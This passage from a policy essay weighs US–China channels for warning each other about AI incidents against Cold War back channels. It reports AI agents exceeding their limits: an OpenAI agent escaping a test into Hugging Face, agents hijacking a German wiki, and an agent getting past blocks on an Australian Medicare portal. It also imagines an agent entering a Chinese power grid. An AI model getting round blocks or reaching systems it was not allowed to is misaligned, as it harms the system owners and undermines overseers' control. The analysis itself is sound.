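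It is unclear whether the dialogue session due in November took place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still listed it as pending on 17 November. Trump and Xi discussed AI two days later, but Bessent had described an exchange between experts, and there seems to be no public report of one. There is also no public sign that either side has used or tested the incident channel. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

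### How a warning would work

Bessent has said that each government should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own country's models, but he gave no deadline for these warnings. EconoTimes notes that public statements do not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. According to Berkowitz, it is also unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report and what each side would have to disclose.

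A recent case shows why the missing definition of "serious" matters. In a September 2026 article on the renewed dialogue, the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing argued for sustained communication, citing reports that an OpenAI agent had escaped during testing into an environment run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Both companies are American, so Washington would have had nothing to report if "serious" means harm to the other country, but should have warned Beijing if it includes any loss of control over an advanced model.

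The phrase "its own models" is also a problem. Bessent has complained of "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Once a developer has released a model for anyone to download, its government may know less about an attack than the victim's government does. A useful channel would have to let the victim's government ask questions as well as let the developer's government send warnings.

Outside experts had begun working on such a system before the summit. In 2025, an article in *Lawfare*, an online publication on law and national security, proposed an AI incidents hotline. In 2026, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, drafted a notification mechanism. Unlike a hotline, a notification mechanism needs rules on which events governments must report.

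MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings in July 2026, recommend a more modest exchange, in which the two countries would share technical best practices without negotiating commitments. They would discuss cybersecurity threats, misuse of AI to make weapons, and reliability failures, but not export controls, policy on open-source models or Chinese access to American models. This could improve each side's testing, but it would not help much in an emergency because officials and technical experts would exchange the information at meetings.

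Their plan has the advantage that neither government has to trust the other to keep a promise. It resembles the exchange on testing that Bessent described in November, although he may not have taken the idea from them. Its weakness is the list of excluded subjects. China used the Geneva meeting to protest American restrictions and may not want a dialogue in which it cannot raise them.

According to the CISS article, China has not publicly set out a clear agenda for the renewed dialogue, leaving the United States to shape many of the proposed topics.

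### Unofficial dialogues

The longest-running unofficial talks are between CISS and the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. They have held 14 rounds of Track II dialogue on AI and international security since October 2019, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). They have also published joint interim findings, and each side has issued three reports on AI terminology. The terminology reports are useful now that the two governments have different names for the technology.

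Brookings (2026) attributes the dialogue's survival to "mutual interest, not mutual trust". It argues that participants can explore new problems before their governments have settled positions, and that this helps shape policy. The argument is plausible, but it comes from one of the organizers, and the number of meetings shows only that the dialogue has lasted. An official proposal traceable to a particular session would be better evidence of influence.

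The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior scientists from China and Western countries. Participants met in Oxford in 2023, recommended "red lines" for AI development in Beijing in 2024, and called AI safety a "global public good" in Venice later that year. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* records that Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers met in Shanghai in July 2025 to discuss AI systems that deceive people. The participants' statements show that prominent scientists in both countries share some concerns about AI, but it is much less certain that the statements changed either government's policy.

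Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs an unofficial US–China Track II dialogue on AI, has a clearer link to government. He sounded out Chinese counterparts on American proposals for the official dialogue, according to an anonymous source in a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. As a private citizen testing a government's ideas on the other side, he has something in common with Frank Holeman, the reporter who carried messages to Bolshakov. There is no public evidence that Mundie has carried messages between Trump and Xi themselves.

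Mundie also wrote *Genesis*, a book about AI, with the former secretary of state Henry Kissinger and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Kissinger met Xi in Beijing in July 2023. That October he and Graham Allison, who wrote *Essence of Decision*, published "The Path to AI Arms Control" in *Foreign Affairs*, urging Biden and Xi to discuss AI privately at their November meeting in Woodside. Kissinger died two weeks after that meeting. The timing is only weak evidence that he persuaded the two governments to discuss AI, because both had their own reasons to do so.

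### Which Cold War precedents do people cite?

The AI incident channel is usually compared to a hotline, and Berkowitz reports that some people have likened it to a Cold War "red telephone". The comparison fits because the channel is meant to carry urgent official messages, but it does not help decide which AI incidents to report.

Arms control is the other common reference, and writers disagree about whether to imitate it. Kissinger and Allison draw on the history of nuclear arms control to argue for limits on AI, while noting that private companies, not governments, lead its development. MacCarthy and Schonander warn against an "arms-control-style deal."

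Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* cites the Pugwash conferences as a precedent for the scientists' meetings. The conferences began in 1957 in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, with about thirty scientists. Noema credits them with influencing several arms control treaties, including the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pugwash is a good match for IDAIS because both rely on scientists' authority rather than on access to a leader.

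Authors writing about AI seem to cite the back channels of 1961–62 much less often, though some may well mention Bolshakov or Dobrynin. Even Kissinger, who ran a private channel with Dobrynin as Richard Nixon's national security adviser, put arms control in the title of his essay on AI. One likely reason is that most of these authors propose institutions that governments can announce and staff. Governments would try to keep a back channel secret, so the lack of public reports of one between Trump and Xi is only weak evidence that none exists.

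## How well does the Cold War comparison hold?

Some journalists compare AI with the Cuban missile crisis. Siobhan Kennedy (2026), in *Comparing 2026 AI race to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis*, proposes calling the present moment the "Bay of Bots" crisis. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), the Harvard scholars Richard Neustadt and Ernest May advised officials to test such comparisons by writing down how a past case resembles the present one, and how it differs, before drawing any lesson from it.

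Like the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War, the United States and China are nuclear-armed rivals that distrust each other. Each worries about mistaking an accident for an attack, and their leaders are willing to deal with each other personally. The two relationships also differ in ways that need more discussion.

| Point of comparison | 1961–62 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate | The President's brother | Bessent and He Lifeng, who also negotiate on trade |
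| Shared danger | Nuclear war | AI accidents and escalation, but each side also fears the other's AI |
| Concession | Jupiter missiles of little military value | No obvious equivalent |
| Checkable facts | Missile sites visible from the air | Computer records, mostly in companies' hands |
| Control | Governments owned the weapons | Companies build and test the models |
| Time | Days over Cuba, months over Berlin | Possibly minutes in a cyber exchange |

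### Speaking for the leader

Soviet leaders knew that Robert Kennedy could take a message straight to the President. Nobody in Washington has quite that role on AI. Bessent leads the talks, but the National Security Council, the State Department and the Pentagon share responsibility for national security policy on AI, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). In China, the Foreign Ministry's arms control department is formally responsible for the subject, while Bessent's counterpart is a vice-premier.

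The Chinese side has a more serious difficulty. Freeman and McFarland explain in *Seatbelts for Speeders* (2026) that junior Chinese officials risk accusations of foreign influence if they deal directly with another government. Nobody wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days.

But Bolshakov and Dobrynin had to wait for instructions too. Trump and Xi, who have met three times this year, also depend less on delegates than did Kennedy and Khrushchev, who met only once as leaders. According to Ng, Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that as long as they were both in charge, "we are never going to have a problem".

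That leaves open what happens when one of them is no longer in charge. Freeman and McFarland suggest a nonpartisan American coordinator, attached to the National Security Council, who would stay on when administrations change. Such an official would find it harder than a president's brother to convince Beijing that he or she spoke for the president.

### A shared danger and something to trade

Kennedy and Khrushchev both understood what a nuclear war would do, while Washington and Beijing share a narrower fear about AI. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, finds that both worry about AI's influence on decisions to use nuclear weapons. She cites a 2021 Chinese position paper warning that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts.

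Each government also sees the other as one of the dangers. In September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published a list of six AI risks that began with the threat to China's political security. He named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities, but did not allege that they had been used against China, according to Martin (2026) in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

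Before the September summit, the newsletter ChinaTalk published a poll by Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, on which subjects the two governments could usefully discuss. Kimmel asked seven former American officials with experience of US–China dialogues and six people from Track II and AI safety work to score twelve topics for value and feasibility. Both groups thought cooperation valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix vulnerabilities in open-source software. The Track II group was more hopeful about almost everything. The sample was small and came from Kimmel's own contacts and referrals, but the former officials' pessimism deserves some weight because they had watched earlier agreements fail.

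The Jupiter missiles also have no obvious modern equivalent. China wants relief from American chip controls, but Washington considers those controls important to its lead in AI. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, has suggested that the talks aim for limits on both countries' AI development, the kind of deal that MacCarthy and Schonander oppose.

A warning system may not need a trade. Lonergan classifies the incident channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other without limiting what they build. The lack of a bargaining chip would matter more in a crisis, when one side needed a reason to back down. Even then, a small concession such as stopping a test or handing over records might be enough.

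Promises about intentions would be less useful. In 2015 the US and China pledged not to conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. Kimmel calls that agreement short-lived and unenforceable because neither side trusted the other to judge intent.

### Evidence, control and time

American aircraft photographed the missile sites in Cuba and later watched Soviet crews take them apart. The AI incidents of 2026 left no such visible evidence, and the companies involved knew more about them than any government did.

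The best-documented case is the intrusion at Hugging Face in July. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber intelligence agency, says OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, accessed Hugging Face's platform during a test of maximum cyber capability. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know at the time. OpenAI later published a 37-page technical account. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

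OpenAI was less open about an earlier episode, in which a swarm of its agents hijacked a German wiki. The company confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, according to a separate Fortune (2026) article. Anthropic's and Google's models also broke into outside systems in 2026.

The first known AI break-in at a government website happened in Australia. On 18 June an OpenAI agent was researching public health spending when it ran into blocks on a Medicare statistics portal. It got around them, reached non-public files and wrote its own files to an internal server, according to ABC News' *'Extreme concern'* (2026). OpenAI discovered this in August and said it then spent time checking the facts. It found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Hall reports in *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere* that OpenAI told the Australian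 government on 10 September, through a generic public email.

These cases are the strongest reason to doubt the Cold War comparison. Kennedy and Khrushchev commanded the weapons they were arguing about, while Trump and Xi would be answering for software that private engineers run. But control was looser in 1962 than it looked. Soviet officers in Cuba shot down the U-2 on 27 October without Moscow's permission. The same day, another U-2, collecting air samples near the North Pole, strayed over Siberia after a navigation error. Khrushchev complained that his forces could easily have taken it for a nuclear bomber. Kennedy explained the mistake in his letter of 28 October and said he regretted it.

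The stray U-2 is probably the closest parallel in the missile crisis to an AI incident, and Kennedy dealt with it in a formal letter, without a back channel. He could do so because the air force had told him what its pilot had done. A president could not explain a break-in by an AI system if the company responsible had not yet noticed it.

However, the victim may notice an intrusion first. Newsday reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and suspected an autonomous AI agent before OpenAI admitted responsibility. If the victim and the developer compared records, either would find it harder to maintain a false story.

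Leaders could have much less time than Kennedy had in 1962, when he debated in secret for six days before announcing the blockade. The experts cited by AsiaOne warn that a government might have only minutes to decide whether an AI system's interference with its nuclear command network was an attack. In an example from Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai, a defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other side mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone understands what happened.

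Jiang wants a military hotline for AI incidents, but a call between officials could easily come too late in that example. Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposes a rule that would take effect earlier, under which only humans could start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. The Australian case had the opposite problem, since twelve weeks passed between the break-in and the email. Quicker detection and reporting by the company would have shortened that delay, but a faster line between governments would not have.

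### China's record with crisis links

Washington and Moscow used their hotline dozens of times, according to Freeman and McFarland. The United States and China set up a presidential phone line in 1998, a defense telephone link in 2008 and a cybercrime hotline in 2016, but China has often declined to use such links in a crisis. After American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, President Jiang Zemin refused for several days to take President Bill Clinton's call.

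In April 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter over the South China Sea, killing the Chinese pilot. The damaged EP-3 landed on the Chinese island of Hainan. China's Foreign Ministry took 12 hours to answer a call from the American ambassador. Beijing released the 24 crew members after 11 days, once Washington had delivered a letter saying it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the unauthorized landing.

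When House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, could not reach their Chinese counterparts. China then suspended talks on military matters, law enforcement and climate change. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister refused Austin's call about it. His ministry said that the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue.

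Freeman and McFarland attribute this pattern partly to a belief that crisis links are "seatbelts for speeders". On this view, American commanders would take more risks with ships and aircraft near China if they could count on a phone call to limit the consequences. Freeman and McFarland report the belief from other experts and quote no Chinese official expressing it. However, the ministry's statement about the balloon is consistent with the belief, since the statement made dialogue depend on American behavior.

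Hu Bo of Peking University argues that the United States and the Soviet Union were militarily balanced, whereas China is weaker than the United States and so cannot be as open. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University says that Beijing puts its ability to retaliate, and the secrecy this requires, ahead of reassurance.

The American case for crisis links starts from the harm that misunderstanding can do. In 1950 Washington received indirect warnings that China would enter the Korean War if American forces crossed the 38th parallel. It did not ask Beijing whether to take them seriously, and China intervened. The links have worked at least once, in the fall of 2020, when Milley used the defense telephone link to assure his Chinese counterpart that Trump would not manufacture a crisis before the election. China seems to have welcomed that call because it feared imminent American military action. It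 apparently saw no comparable danger in the balloon incident.

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, argue that regular meetings with a narrow scope can last, citing the maritime safety talks that the US and Chinese militaries began in 1998. The talks have lasted, but China cancelled them after Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan and did not resume them until 2024. They are better evidence that routine contact can last than that it will continue during a crisis.

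The "speeders" argument could apply to AI companies too. Beijing might suspect that American developers would keep running dangerous tests while Washington apologized through the incident channel. Yet Jiang's proposal shows that some Chinese specialists want a hotline. A text-based line might suit China's hierarchy better than a telephone. Christian Ruhl, a specialist in global risks whom Freeman and McFarland cite, suggests letting an official acknowledge a message without formally replying, so that the sender at least knows it arrived.

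### The Pakistan channel

The secret messages that Richard Nixon and Chinese premier Zhou Enlai exchanged through Pakistan in 1970–71 are a closer precedent in one way, because they connected Washington with Beijing. The two governments had held regular talks since the 1950s. Freeman and McFarland say those talks may have been little more than "structured shouting matches", though they are credited with lowering the risk of war.

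In October 1970 Nixon asked Pakistan's president, Yahya Khan, to tell the Chinese that he wanted high-level contact. Zhou replied that this was the first time an American proposal had come "from a Head, through a Head, to a Head". Pakistan's ambassador in Washington hand-delivered the Chinese messages to Kissinger. In July 1971 Kissinger flew secretly from Pakistan to Beijing, and a few days later Nixon announced that he would visit China.

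Yahya's rank removed any doubt about who had sent the messages. But Washington and Beijing were using the channel to improve relations, not to manage a crisis. Replies took weeks, which did little harm because neither side faced an immediate threat from the other and both wanted a counterweight to the Soviet Union. The arrangement also made Washington dependent on its intermediary. When Pakistan's army began killing civilians in East Pakistan in March 1971, Nixon avoided condemning Yahya, partly to protect the contact with China.

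A third country could still help two governments begin talks that neither wanted to propose openly, but the United States and China have already begun talks on AI. An intermediary would only slow down an urgent warning between them.

### An AI agent in the power grid

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent on questions about energy use. The agent runs into a block, gets around it and enters the network of a Chinese power company, where it writes files to an internal server. An OpenAI agent did much the same in Australia. In this hypothetical case, Chinese engineers find the files before the American company notices anything.

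Beijing would have reasons to suspect the US government. In August 2026, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian accused Washington of placing cyberattack capabilities in China's critical infrastructure in preparation for large-scale destruction. Lin cited an alleged National Security Agency operation against China's National Time Service Center, according to *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026). Unexplained files in a power company's network would look like another US operation. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told Siobhan Kennedy that the two governments need a channel to convince each other that an AI agent carried out such a break-in on its own.

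Washington could use a hotline to give the first official answer, saying that the operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation, and ask Beijing not to retaliate while it found out more. At first, "under investigation" might be the only true answer, because the government would have to find the company and the company would have to find the fault. The hotline wouldn't help if Beijing distrusted the answer or refused to talk. Now that real agents have escaped from tests, a government could also use the hotline to pass off its own spying as another escape, though an official message would at least put that lie on record.

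A back channel would be more useful for agreeing on what to do next. A trusted envoy could offer to halt the test, share sensitive records and arrange an apology, and could find out privately what Beijing needed to let the matter drop. But the envoy might know little about AI and could repeat a company's mistaken account in good faith. Beijing would also have to wonder whether the envoy's assurances were false, like the one Khrushchev sent through Bolshakov.

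Track II contacts could help with the technical question. Researchers who already knew each other could explain whether a model was likely to behave this way and which records would show it. They could pass on a government's worries, as Track II participants did before Milley's call in 2020. But they could not speak for either government, and a government might mistake a casual suggestion for an offer, as happened with Scali and Feklisov. A government could also mislead the other side by giving its own researchers incomplete records.

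If a Chinese agent broke into an American power company, U.S. officials would face the same uncertainty and might also find that nobody in Beijing would take their call.

In either case, the best evidence of an accident would be the agent's instructions and the record of its actions, which the developer would hold. Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue that would review incidents afterwards, with technical officials and industry representatives in its working groups. There the two sides could compare the developer's records with the power company's. Both would have something to lose, since the developer would have to reveal details of an unreleased model and the power company would have to show how it monitors its network.
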